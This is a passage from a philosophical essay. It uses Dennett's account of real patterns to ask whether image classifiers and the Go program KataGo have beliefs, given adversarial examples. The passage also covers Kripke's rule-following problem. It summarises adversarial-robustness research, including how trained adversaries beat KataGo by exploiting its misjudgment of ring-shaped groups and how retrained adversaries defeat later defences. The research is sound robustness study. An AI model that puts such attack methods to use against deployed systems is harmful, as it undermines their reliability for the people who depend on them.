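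So anyone who only needs to predict how a classifier will label ordinary holiday photographs can mostly ignore these errors. But the same result is a problem for anyone who has an opponent, because testing a classifier on random changes shows almost nothing about how it will perform under attack.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave another reason to treat adversarial errors like ordinary ones. Classifiers make some mistakes when pictures contain a lot of random speckle, which nobody finds surprising. They argued that adversarial errors are the nearest members of the same set of mistakes. If the boundary is flat, the distance *d* from a picture to the nearest error is

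*d* = −*s* × Φ⁻¹(*m*)

Here *s* is the typical size of the random change to each pixel value, *m* is the share of randomly changed copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations (−2.33 for a share of 1%). If *s* is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the random changes have a typical length of 5.54, more than twenty times the distance to the nearest error.

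Ford and colleagues tested this formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, and most of the nearest errors they could find were at about the distance it predicted. In one example, adding random changes with a typical length of 31.4 to a photograph of a panda made an ImageNet classifier call it a miniature poodle about once in a thousand tries. From this rate, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle" error, and an attack found one at 0.189. In a plotted slice through the space of pictures, the random error and the adversarial one lay in the same connected region.

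If we count the rare "poodle" under heavy speckle as noise, it seems arbitrary to treat a "poodle" from the near edge of the same region differently. But the formula predicts only where the errors are. Jones needs to know how often he will meet them, and an opponent can choose the nearest one every time.

Later results fit the account only in part. Besides the ImageNet classifier, Sutton and colleagues tested networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 classes. For about 41% of the test pictures they could attack, random changes ten times as large as the attack produced at least one error. This would be almost impossible if the boundary were flat and at the distance of the attack, so either the boundaries curve or the attack missed closer errors. Ford and colleagues had already found an exception themselves, a network for handwritten digits that resisted small attacks but did no better on random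 changes.

Stevinson and colleagues also found that errors on defective pictures can fall sharply while adversarial errors barely change. As they widened the narrow layer in their vision transformers, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1% on untouched CIFAR-10 pictures and from 50.2% to 77.2% on pictures with blur, speckle, weather effects and other common defects. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. This does not refute the formula, which covers one kind of random change, because the test mixed fifteen kinds of defect. But it casts doubt on whether adversarial errors will fade away as classifiers get better at ordinary pictures.

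Adversarial errors also tend to look different from ordinary ones. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary errors were mostly close to that boundary, on pictures that people also find harder. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the attacker could use only pictures that belonged to the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the rest resembled ordinary errors on difficult pictures. So in that task, roughly a tenth of the adversarial errors were of a kind we would normally attribute to noise.

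"Ordinary use" can also be less safe than it seems. Ford and colleagues tested a classifier on heavily speckled photographs, and it got 57% of them right. It got only 10% right when the same photographs were saved as compressed JPEG files, although a person can hardly see the difference. In one case, its answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%. Nobody had attacked these pictures, so a change of file format alone could make Jones's budget for errors fail.

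### Ella

A rare error can still be grave, but Dennett denied that a description of someone's mind has to get the gravest cases right. In his example, Brown and Jones each ascribe beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree on most points and both predict her behaviour well, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones does not.

Dennett thought that if Ella does kill herself, it need not follow that Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Jones can attribute his failure to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. The evidence would shift in Brown's favor in her last moments. But Dennett argued that to predict her suicide earlier, they would have had to leave the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and both had agreed to ignore details at that level to make prediction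 practical.

If even this failure can be noise, mislabelling a panda does not seem enough to refute a description. Dennett also set a fairly modest standard for success. He thought that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves.

But Dennett's example also assumes that Brown and Jones each win some of their disagreements, and that there might be "no pattern in the victories" that either could use to improve. Under attack, Jones's losses do have a pattern, because the opponent knows before the bet which picture he will get wrong, having made it to fool him. If someone could make Ella do the opposite of what Jones predicted whenever they liked, Jones could hardly go on calling his failures noise.

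### Errors that someone can produce at will

Chaitin's definition helps make this objection precise. Random exceptions need a long description because we have to list them one by one, but exceptions that someone produces by a method may need a much shorter one.

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 possible labels is given 900 pictures, and an attacker has altered 90 of them so that it labels each one "ostrich", as Szegedy and colleagues did. Jones, who doesn't know about the attack, needs 418 bits to specify which pictures are exceptions and about ten more for each wrong label, for a total of about 1,300 bits. If the altered pictures arrived in one batch, about 30 bits are enough to specify where the batch starts, how long it is, and the label "ostrich". Someone who knows about the attack can therefore see a pattern in almost everything that Jones calls noise.

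This example is unusually favorable to the objection. If the attacker had scattered the altered pictures through the series and accepted any wrong label, an outsider would still need most of the 1,300 bits. The attacker could work out the labels by running the network, but a modern classifier has millions of weights, so including a copy of it would not give a short description of 90 exceptions. The attacker needs to include the copy only once, however, and it will cover any number of further exceptions.

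The hidden patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, and the overlaps that Stevinson and colleagues used to derive their attacks, suggest that the exceptions share more structure than they seem to. Sutton and colleagues proved that, in simplified models of a classifier, a perturbation that works on one picture will probably work on others of the same class. Where that is true, a description of one perturbation covers many errors.

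The error rate can itself be a sign of a pattern. A frame in which every dot is an exception is a perfect bar code with the colours reversed, so describing it requires no list of exceptions. A two-colour frame is hardest to describe at 50% noise and becomes easier to describe above that. Similarly, if a classifier had only two labels and Jones was right about 5% of the chosen pictures, anyone who knew which pictures had been chosen could bet against him and win 95% of the time. This is less useful with a thousand labels, since ruling out "panda" leaves 999 possibilities.

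An attacker can produce such errors with little control over the change to the input. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) examines "semi-random" changes, in which the attacker can only combine a small set of randomly chosen directions. Changes that were mostly random and only mildly adversarial could still fool the best classifiers of the time. So there is no sharp line between errors that happen by chance and errors that someone chooses.

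Some engineers nevertheless accept a few harmful changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "probabilistic robustness", a training method that aims for the right answer after most small changes to a picture and allows a small proportion of failures. This reduces ordinary accuracy less than training against the worst case does. In effect, the method makes Jones's attitude to noise a training target. That is sensible if changes to pictures occur by chance, but an opponent would look for the failures that the training allowed.

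Dennett's answer to the objection that one person's noise is another person's pattern was that Jones's bar code was still real after Brown found a regularity in Jones's noise. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same facts in different numbers. Dennett thought that two interpretations could differ more than this, making different predictions and disagreeing about which data were noise, and yet both describe real patterns, with no further fact to decide between them.

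Paul Churchland believed that neuroscience would one day find a pattern so much clearer than the one we describe with beliefs that we would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett replied that a detailed enough account of the brain is bound to predict some of what looks like noise from the intentional stance, but that it would take more calculation, as lower stances usually do. By the same reasoning, an attacker who can calculate the classifier's errors from its weights has not shown that the intentional description is false.

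This seems right as a defence of the pattern, but it does not excuse Jones for ignoring the errors. Brown was only a rival forecaster whose success took nothing away from Jones, whereas the attacker supplies the pictures and profits when Jones is wrong. Jones's growing wealth was his evidence that his pattern was real, and a determined attacker would soon bankrupt him. He could bet only on pictures that nobody has altered, but he would then have to count the words of that restriction as part of his description.

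### Whether noise needs a clean process beneath it

Jones judges his pattern only by its results, whereas the philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted to know what produces the pattern. Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists in the brain, where it should be clearer and less noisy. On this view, a hidden process produces the pattern in a pure form, and noise is the slips, mistaken observations and other more or less random obstructions that then partly cover it up. Frames A to F fit this description because the program started with a perfect bar code and then added the wrong dots.

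Dennett made a second set of frames to show that a similar pattern can arise without a pure original. He scattered black dots around five positions, most thickly at the centre of each, which gave five blurred bars. A simple program then repeatedly picked three dots in a column at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. The bars gradually acquired fairly sharp edges. Someone who looks closely can tell the two sets apart, because more of the edges in the second set are slightly out of place. But Dennett thought it could be rational to ignore the difference and call them all bar codes.

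In Dennett's view, beliefs are more like the second set. The processes in a brain are complicated and have no clear boundaries, and they look definite partly because people report them in separate words. The order we find in someone's behaviour could be the statistical effect of many small events, with no inner process that follows the rules of reasoning exactly.

Image classifiers seem closer to the second set too. The same arithmetic gives "panda" for the original photograph and "gibbon" for the altered one. As far as anyone knows, the classifier does not first work out the right answer and then corrupt it. If Fodor's requirement applied to classifiers, it would count against their having beliefs even when they were right, because they seem to contain no purer pattern.

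Superposition complicates this a little. In the earlier example with 400 overlapping features, the interference was usually too weak to matter, which looks rather like Fodor's pure pattern with something laid over it. However, his obstructions are more or less random, while the interference in an attack is not. Gorton and Lewis point out that the mathematical results on recovering many features from a few dimensions guarantee success only with high probability under random conditions, and give no guarantee under adversarial ones.

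Stevinson and colleagues say it is an open question whether networks only suppress interference as a nuisance or also use it. If they use it, interference helps produce the right answers on ordinary pictures, and we cannot separate it from the process that makes the classifier look like a believer.

Dennett's alternative to Fodor is more plausible for classifiers, but it shows why an attacker is such a problem. A regularity that is the statistical effect of many small events lasts only while those events don't all push in the same direction, and an attacker makes them all do so.

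### How many ways there are to divide data

If two rival patterns can both be real, it is natural to ask how many can be. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, answers that they all are. We can write any set of data *E* as

*E* = *A* + *R*

where *A* is any pattern we like and *R* is whatever remains when we subtract it. A different choice of *A* gives a different remainder, but the sum is always the same. So there are infinitely many ways to divide the same data into pattern and noise.

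Scientists regularly use more than one pattern in the same data. McAllister's example is measurements of sea level around the world. The simplest pattern is a slightly flattened globe, on which the sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. A more complicated pattern has broad hills and valleys, which come from differences in gravity and make the sea near Iceland some 150 metres higher than the sea near Sri Lanka. Tides, winds and currents cause smaller differences, and the sea is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. Someone who studies the Earth's rotation can treat the hills, valleys and tides as noise, but someone who studies tides cannot treat the tides as noise.

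McAllister rejects both tests he finds in Dennett for whether a pattern is real. One is whether the pattern predicts new data. If a pattern fits the old data with 1% noise and the new data with 95%, he would say that the pattern is still there and that we have learned how noisy it is in the new data. Calling it unreal would require a limit on noise, and a limit we chose for our own convenience could not determine what exists.

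The other test is whether the pattern shortens the description of the data. McAllister objects that the result depends on what else influenced the data. If we keep the cause of a pattern fixed but change the other causes, we can make a rival pattern give the shorter description. The same structure in the world would then pass the test in one experiment and fail it in another.

An attacker does very nearly what this argument describes, changing the pictures but not the network. "The label matches what the picture shows" is an efficient description of the network's labels for ordinary photographs, but "the label is always 'ostrich'" is a better one for photographs altered to get that label. If McAllister is right, this reversal does not show that the first pattern was unreal.

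But his conclusion does little to support the idea that the classifier has beliefs. If all patterns are real, then "it labels everything an ostrich" is also a real pattern in its labels for ordinary photographs, only with enormous noise. The same is true of any other description. Dennett wanted to exclude some of them. He remarked that astrologers see a rich system of patterns in events, but that nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns.

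McAllister and Dennett are also asking somewhat different questions. McAllister asks which patterns are evidence of causes in the world, and he insists that the answer must not depend on our interests. Dennett needed only a description of the data more compact than the bit map, and he let the amount of noise we accept depend on our interests. He can therefore agree that no particular percentage of errors separates believers from other things.

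He can also accept that a pattern may be real in one set of data and absent from another. Suppose a classifier labels each of 900 pictures as showing a panda or not, and someone who can see the pictures describes its answers by saying that it believes what they show. If an opponent spoils 90 of the answers, the bit counts are the same as for the frames, and the description still saves about 440 of the 900 bits. If the opponent spoils half of the answers, the description saves nothing, and there is no longer a pattern for the errors to be exceptions to. With 90 answers spoiled, the pattern would be real by Dennett's test, but Jones would already have been ruined if he had risked 50 to win 1 on each answer.

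## Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo, a leading free Go program, closely resembles Dennett's chess computer, because people can usually predict its play by looking for the strongest move. But researchers have trained opponents that beat KataGo in nearly every game using only legal moves, even though these opponents lose to beginners.

### Groups and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

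Most large groups branch like a tree, but occasionally one joins up with itself to form a ring around enemy stones. The ordinary rules apply to the ring, so it is no safer than any other group with the same eyes and liberties.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026), KataGo's creator, David Wu, explained how the program works. A neural network takes a position and outputs the most plausible next moves and each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out the promising moves and applies the network to the positions they lead to. The search plays better than the network alone, so KataGo uses it to play many games against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict that stronger play.

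Anyone who says that KataGo believes it is ahead can compare that claim with the program's estimated chance of winning.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the strict scoring rules for computer Go.

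We can make sense of this mistake by revising the information we ascribe to KataGo. Human players would probably have agreed to count some of the adversary's stones as captured and given KataGo the win. Perhaps KataGo treated the game as won under human conventions, although it had trained with the strict rules. After early passing was banned, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it won by capturing a large ring of stones. Engineers measure KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the new adversary beat the unprotected version in 97.3% of games. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

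Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but is otherwise a weak player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Someone who knew only that KataGo was a very strong player would have predicted that it would beat anyone who loses to amateurs.

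Another member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and still won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would win almost every game against any opponent.

KataGo is still extremely strong in ordinary play. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had become the first professional to beat it in an official game. He had a two-stone head start. He went on to win the series, a first for a human according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

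### Confident until the capture

In the games the adversary wins, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game. It then drops sharply, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In one game the expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time up to move 189. The expert thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found a saving move.

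More search helps, but not reliably. The expert chose ten positions in which KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it selected a winning move in eight of the ten. Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Even a billion visits did not produce a correct move in any of them.

They also compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The difference broke the ring but left the score, the safety of each group and the best next move almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

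Inside the network, the clearest difference between such positions appeared at layer 26, in two or three of its 256 channels, each a grid of activations that covers the whole board. No earlier layer showed a comparable difference. The same channels differed between the ordinary KataGo and a later version that had trained on rings. When Wang and colleagues compared two positions in which the ring was already broken, these channels no longer stood out. The error may start earlier, though, since the two versions of the network began to differ several layers before layer 26.

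Wu suggested a cause in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network mostly passes information between neighbouring points, one step per layer. It could count a group's liberties by adding them up from stone to stone. If a count of three reaches a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own, the network would pass a count of four to the west.

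This works for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the counts can travel round and add the same liberties again, so a ring with five liberties might seem to have ten or fifteen. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A method that fails only on them therefore rarely fails, and training is unlikely to replace it with a more complicated one.

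Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. But KataGo's network also receives liberty counts from a hand-written algorithm, as Wang and colleagues mention, so it should not have to do all the counting itself. In the 2026 interview, Wu said people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake, and described another shortcut that could cause it. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it, but this rule of thumb can fail when the group forms a ring.

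### Attempts to repair it

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had since December 2022 started a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Tseng and colleagues trained it further against a defended version, with 8% of the computing that the defence had used, its win rate rose from 0% to as much as 92%.

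For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had met, but not the next one. The table gives results for both defences, but the win rates are not directly comparable because KataGo is harder to beat when it searches more.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Ring adversary | Adversary's win rate |
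|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | 32 | Original | 0% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | Retrained | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | Retrained | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | Retrained | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | From the final round | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Trained separately | 81% |

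As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the type of network caused the weakness. Information in a convolutional network spreads mainly from neighbour to neighbour, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. The new program played at a professional level but still lost to ring attacks, so Wu's account of how convolutional networks count can't be the whole explanation.

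Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play caused the weakness, because a program that plays only itself may never have to learn about rings. But networks trained on human games can have it too. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. Using 24 of the original adversary's recorded games, the researchers estimated the probability of a successful attack at 70.44% for a convolutional network and 23.91% for one that also contained transformer layers. So the type of network seems to affect how serious the weakness is. Large rings are rare in both self-play and human games.

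Wu said in the 2026 interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its developers keep adding examples. But he called the research problem "still unsolved", since there are too many possible combinations to cover. KataGo has since gained its own transformer networks, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that they make fewer errors in complicated fights. Given the results of Tseng and colleagues, the change probably hasn't removed the weakness altogether.

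### Whether KataGo believes its group is safe

In intentional terms, KataGo wants to win and wrongly believes that its group is safe. This description fits KataGo better than any similar one fits the altered panda. It explains why KataGo plays elsewhere when the ring is threatened and why it rates its chances so highly. It also meets Dennett's requirement that a false belief have mostly true ones behind it, since KataGo judges ordinary positions better than any human.

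But the belief could also be an empty label. If we ascribe it only after KataGo has failed to defend the ring, we have just described the failure again. The ascription is useful if it lets us predict what KataGo will do.

The expert who beat the top-ranked bot could do this. KataGo plays very well on most of the board, so the expert had to expect it to play well in general but neglect the ring. Once we attribute to KataGo the false belief that the group is safe, we can predict its moves in the usual way, by asking what a strong player with that belief would do. Such a player would not waste a move defending the group.

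But assuming that KataGo is rational does not supply this premise, because a rational player of its strength would see that the ring was in danger. We also cannot excuse KataGo as we would a person who did not hear a question, because its input contains every stone on the board. We have to learn about its trouble with rings from its past games or its design. Dennett's asylum attendant similarly had to learn how a patient responded to suggestions, and Dennett counted this as a kind of design stance. So we can still use the intentional stance to predict most of what KataGo does, but only after another stance has supplied the belief.

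Like Stich's lemonade seller, KataGo had all the information it needed. Stich's test was whether we can imagine making such a mistake ourselves. If Wu is right about the liberties, we easily can, because someone counting the guests at a round table can forget where they started and count a few of them twice.

The comparison has limits. The boy would notice his mistake if a customer pointed it out, and a person who had lost one game this way would watch for rings in the next. KataGo's weights do not change between games, so the same trick keeps working. More search is a little like a second look, and it corrected eight of the ten errors the expert examined, but a mistake that remains after a billion visits is hard to regard as a slip.

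The pairs of positions are a more serious problem for the intentional description. A belief that a group is safe should depend on what affects the group's safety. KataGo's estimate changed sharply when one or two stones broke the ring, even though the group was in as much danger as before. Someone could reply that KataGo has the more general false belief that rings are safe, which would explain the change.

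But a player who believed this would have a reason to build rings whenever a group was in trouble. Large rings are so rare in KataGo's games against itself that it has had little chance to learn about them. Their rarity isn't conclusive evidence against the belief, because forming a ring takes moves and a strong player usually has better ways to save a group. Still, saying that KataGo counts some liberties twice would explain the pairs without ascribing to it a theory about rings.

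### A strong player, except around rings

We could instead stop trying to say what KataGo believes about the ring and call it a strong player except around rings. This is less informative than a design-level account. If KataGo relies on shortcuts that fail when a group joins up with itself, we should expect the error to disappear when the ring is broken and other programs with similar training to share it. The exception alone gives us no reason to check for either. Both predictions hold, and when Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on such positions, all three badly misjudged them.

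The ring exception refers to something on the board that has a meaning in the game, so a player can remember it during a game and see whether it applies, without knowing anything about neural networks. For most image perturbations, the comparable description is "It recognizes animals, except in pictures that an attacker has altered." This is just as short, but it mentions only where the picture came from, and nobody can tell by looking whether a picture has been altered. A more exact description of one perturbation would be a list of about 150,000 numbers.

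KataGo also has a weakness that doesn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues found an adversary that beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, at 512 visits, without using them. KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back, when a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the same research, a KataGo developer reported that switching to a different version of this rule did not change the network's predictions. The rule hardly ever affects the result of a game, so the network had apparently not learned when it matters. We can state this exception briefly too, but we now need two exceptions to describe KataGo's play.

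The ring exception also excludes too much. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common in ordinary games and cause no trouble. After several years of extra training, KataGo also evaluates most large rings correctly. The developer explained that fights around rings differ in the size of the ring, the kind of eye it has, the liberties of each group and the state of the stones inside, among other things. Each new adversary finds one or two combinations that KataGo still gets wrong and misses many others.

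In 2022, "except around rings" was a short and fairly accurate description of where KataGo failed. Training on rings has since made the errors rarer, so the same description would now lead us to expect mistakes in many positions that KataGo plays well. An accurate list of the remaining failures would be very long, and nobody knows what belongs on it.

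## Whether a belief-and-goal description can cover only some inputs

Nobody can list all the inputs on which KataGo or an image classifier will fail. We could instead specify which inputs a belief-and-goal description covers. The classifier would then have beliefs about what ordinary photographs show, and the description would not apply to the altered panda.

To make this precise, suppose that someone ascribes beliefs *B* and goals *G* to a system *S* on a domain *D*, the set of inputs that the description is meant to cover. On this proposal, *S* has those beliefs and goals on *D* if

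bits for *D* + bits for *B* and *G* + bits for the exceptions inside *D* < bits for the best rival description

The rival must also describe how *S* responds to the inputs in *D*. The formula extends Dennett's criterion, which compares a description with a complete listing of the data and adds no penalty for stating the description's limits. The proposal is stricter than his because it adds that penalty and requires the description to be shorter than any rival, but it is more lenient because it ignores everything outside *D*.

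The number of bits needed to state *D* can decide the result. Suppose a classifier answers "panda" or "not panda" for 900 pictures, half of which an opponent has altered, and it is right about every unaltered one. If the opponent altered the last 450, it takes ten bits to specify where the alterations begin and about 40 more to state the beliefs and goals. The total is 50 bits, compared with 450 for listing the answers to the unaltered pictures. But if the altered pictures are scattered through the series, it takes 895 bits to specify which they are. That brings the total to 935 bits, more than twice the length of the listing, although the classifier does just as well on unaltered pictures as before.

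We also need to limit what counts as a rival description, because a copy of the network describes the network's answers perfectly. Copying a classifier with ten million 16-bit weights takes 160 million bits. If the classifier has 1,000 labels and is wrong about 5% of the pictures in *D*, listing the exceptions to the intentional description takes about 0.8 bits per picture. The copy is therefore shorter after about 200 million pictures, and the classifier would lose its beliefs merely because people had used it a lot. We can avoid this by counting only rivals that someone can use without running the system. Dennett would probably have accepted this limit, since he treated the heavy computation that lower stances need as a reason to prefer the intentional one.

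### Newton's mechanics and the Game of Life

*Real Patterns* contains two precedents for restricting a description in this way. One is Newton's mechanics, which engineers still use instead of Einstein's for most everyday calculations. Dennett gave it as an example of accepting some error to make calculation easier, but it also shows what a good domain looks like. Newton's formula for the momentum of a moving object gives a result that is too low by a fraction of about

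*v*² / 2*c*²

where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. For an airliner, this is less than one part in a trillion. At a tenth of the speed of light, it is about half a percent. An engineer who knows how much error a project can tolerate can therefore calculate in advance how fast things can move before Newton's mechanics becomes unsafe to use.

A classifier's errors do not grow gradually like this. An invisible change to a picture was enough to switch its label from "panda" to "gibbon", and nobody has a comparably simple formula for predicting which pictures a large network will get wrong.

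The other precedent comes from the Game of Life. Three "on" cells in a row become a column of three at the next step, then a row again, and keep alternating unless another configuration interferes. Dennett called this a flasher. He noted that generalizations about such objects need a clause like "usually" or "provided nothing encroaches", because stray debris can break the objects.

That clause would be empty if it meant only "provided nothing stops the flasher from flashing", but we can replace it with a condition about cells. Cells respond only to their immediate neighbours, so a disturbance can travel at most one cell per step. If every other cell within 100 cells of the flasher is off, the flasher is certain to keep flashing for the next 100 steps. Someone could check this condition without knowing what flashers do. The condition is stricter than necessary, since it excludes some cases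 in which debris would have passed by harmlessly.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online post about agency and AI safety, applies a similar restriction to beliefs and goals. It says that predictions from the intentional stance will fail under certain "distributional shifts", or changes in the kind of input a system receives. It compares this to using the design stance to predict what a computer will do in liquid helium. The post presents the point as part of Dennett's position, but the failures Dennett discussed in *True Believers* were mostly due to the believer's condition, such as fatigue, whereas a distributional shift can change a system's input without impairing the system.

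### The lectern, the coin and the stopped clock

If we can freely choose which cases a description has to cover, we can attribute beliefs and goals to anything. We could say that a coin wants to land heads if we count only the tosses where it does, or that a stopped clock knows the time if we count only the two minutes a day when it is right.

Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, makes the same point about dispositions, tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain conditions. Any claim about a disposition is true if we choose the right ideal conditions. Even a steel mug is fragile if we can choose how cold it is and what hits it. Kowalenko concludes that theories that appeal to dispositions have to limit which kinds of idealization they allow.

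Dennett's own example was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. This description doesn't need a restricted domain, because its prediction comes true everywhere. Dennett objected that it gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

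The philosopher Mark Richard argued that Dennett had not solved the problem. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, answered that a single successful prediction hardly counts. We only ever get one prediction for the lectern, but when we assume that a person is rational, we can immediately make as many different predictions as we like, most of them much better than chance. This is why he had required a believer's behaviour to be "voluminously" predictable.

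The proposed formula also rejects all three cases. To state the coin's domain, we would have to list the tosses that came up heads, which takes about as many bits as listing the results. The clock's domain can be stated briefly, but "it always shows twenty past four" is a shorter description of what the clock does. For the lectern, "it does nothing" is shorter than any description that gives it beliefs about the civilized world.

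We can choose the domain freely without making everything a believer, if we count the length of the domain's specification as part of the description's length. Harder cases arise when the domain is short and plausible but depends on the belief-and-goal description it is supposed to protect.

### Kripke's argument about addition

A description is bound to succeed if the cases where it fails are excluded. The philosopher Saul Kripke criticized a theory of rule-following for this kind of exclusion in his 1982 book about Wittgenstein.

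Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and now answers 125 to "68 + 57". A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 for everything else. All the person's past answers fit both functions. The sceptic asks which fact about the person makes 125 the right answer rather than 5 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022).

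One suggestion is that the person meant addition because they were disposed to give the sum. But nobody is disposed to give the sum of two numbers that are too long to read in a lifetime, and people are also disposed to make mistakes. The encyclopedia describes someone who regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to "19 + 19". If dispositions determined what people meant, this person would be calculating some strange function correctly instead of adding badly.

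Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, sets out Kripke's objection to the view that only dispositions in ideal conditions count. If we can describe the ideal conditions only as those in which the person gives the right answer, we have used the idea of a right answer to explain what makes an answer right. Guardo adds that we cannot define the right answer as the one people would settle on after correcting themselves, because some people never withdraw their mistakes.

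The choice of a classifier's domain can be circular in the same way. If we describe the classifier as aiming to report what a picture shows, the altered panda lies outside the domain and "gibbon" is clearly a mistake. If we describe it as aiming to report patterns of pixels that accompany certain labels, the domain includes every picture and "gibbon" may be correct. Excluding the altered panda because the classifier got it wrong assumes the first description, so we can't then use the domain to argue for that description.

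Kripke thought "a little experimentation" would show that looking for a definition without this fault was futile, but Guardo points out that he did not prove it. The philosopher Jared Warren later proposed a definition that avoids mentioning right answers. Warren counts a situation as normal if nothing inside or outside the person, such as drink, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air, is interfering with their thinking. On his definition, someone means addition if they give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as they face more questions.

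The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this does not exclude someone who means a different function and gives the sum by mistake. There are infinitely many such functions, and it is hard to see how conditions that never mention meaning could exclude them all. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a fact that settles what a person means, but less serious for Dennett, who did not think there always was such a fact. He only needs normal conditions that we can state without mentioning right answers, and Warren's definition seems to show that we can.

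But Warren's conditions would not exclude the altered panda, because nothing is interfering with the classifier when it processes that picture. The classifier is like a sober, well-rested person answering a trick question. Warren's ratio also depends on who asks the questions, since an opponent who knew a person's weak spots could keep the ratio from falling.

Another way to deal with exceptions is to expect less of the system. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* argues that critics have exaggerated how many exceptions there are and how much they differ. For the psychological exceptions, it proposes setting a suitably undemanding requirement, rather than requiring the sum of any pair of numbers. We could similarly say that the classifier's goal is only to label most pictures correctly. This helps on ordinary photographs, where the classifier meets that goal, but not under attack,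 where an ordinary network may get every picture wrong.

We could also idealize the system and leave the inputs alone. On this approach, KataGo counts as believing that its ring is in danger, because it would find the saving move if it could search long enough. The philosopher Paul Boghossian criticized a similar claim about addition. To add numbers of any size, a person might need a brain as large as the universe. A person with such a brain would also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but this does not show that ordinary people have the potential to win the world championship. Similarly, the moves a much more powerful KataGo would find are weak evidence of what the actual one believes.

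### What makes a domain acceptable

These objections suggest that a domain should meet four conditions. It should be defined independently of where the description succeeds, simple to state, able to predict new cases, and wide enough to cover the situations people care about.

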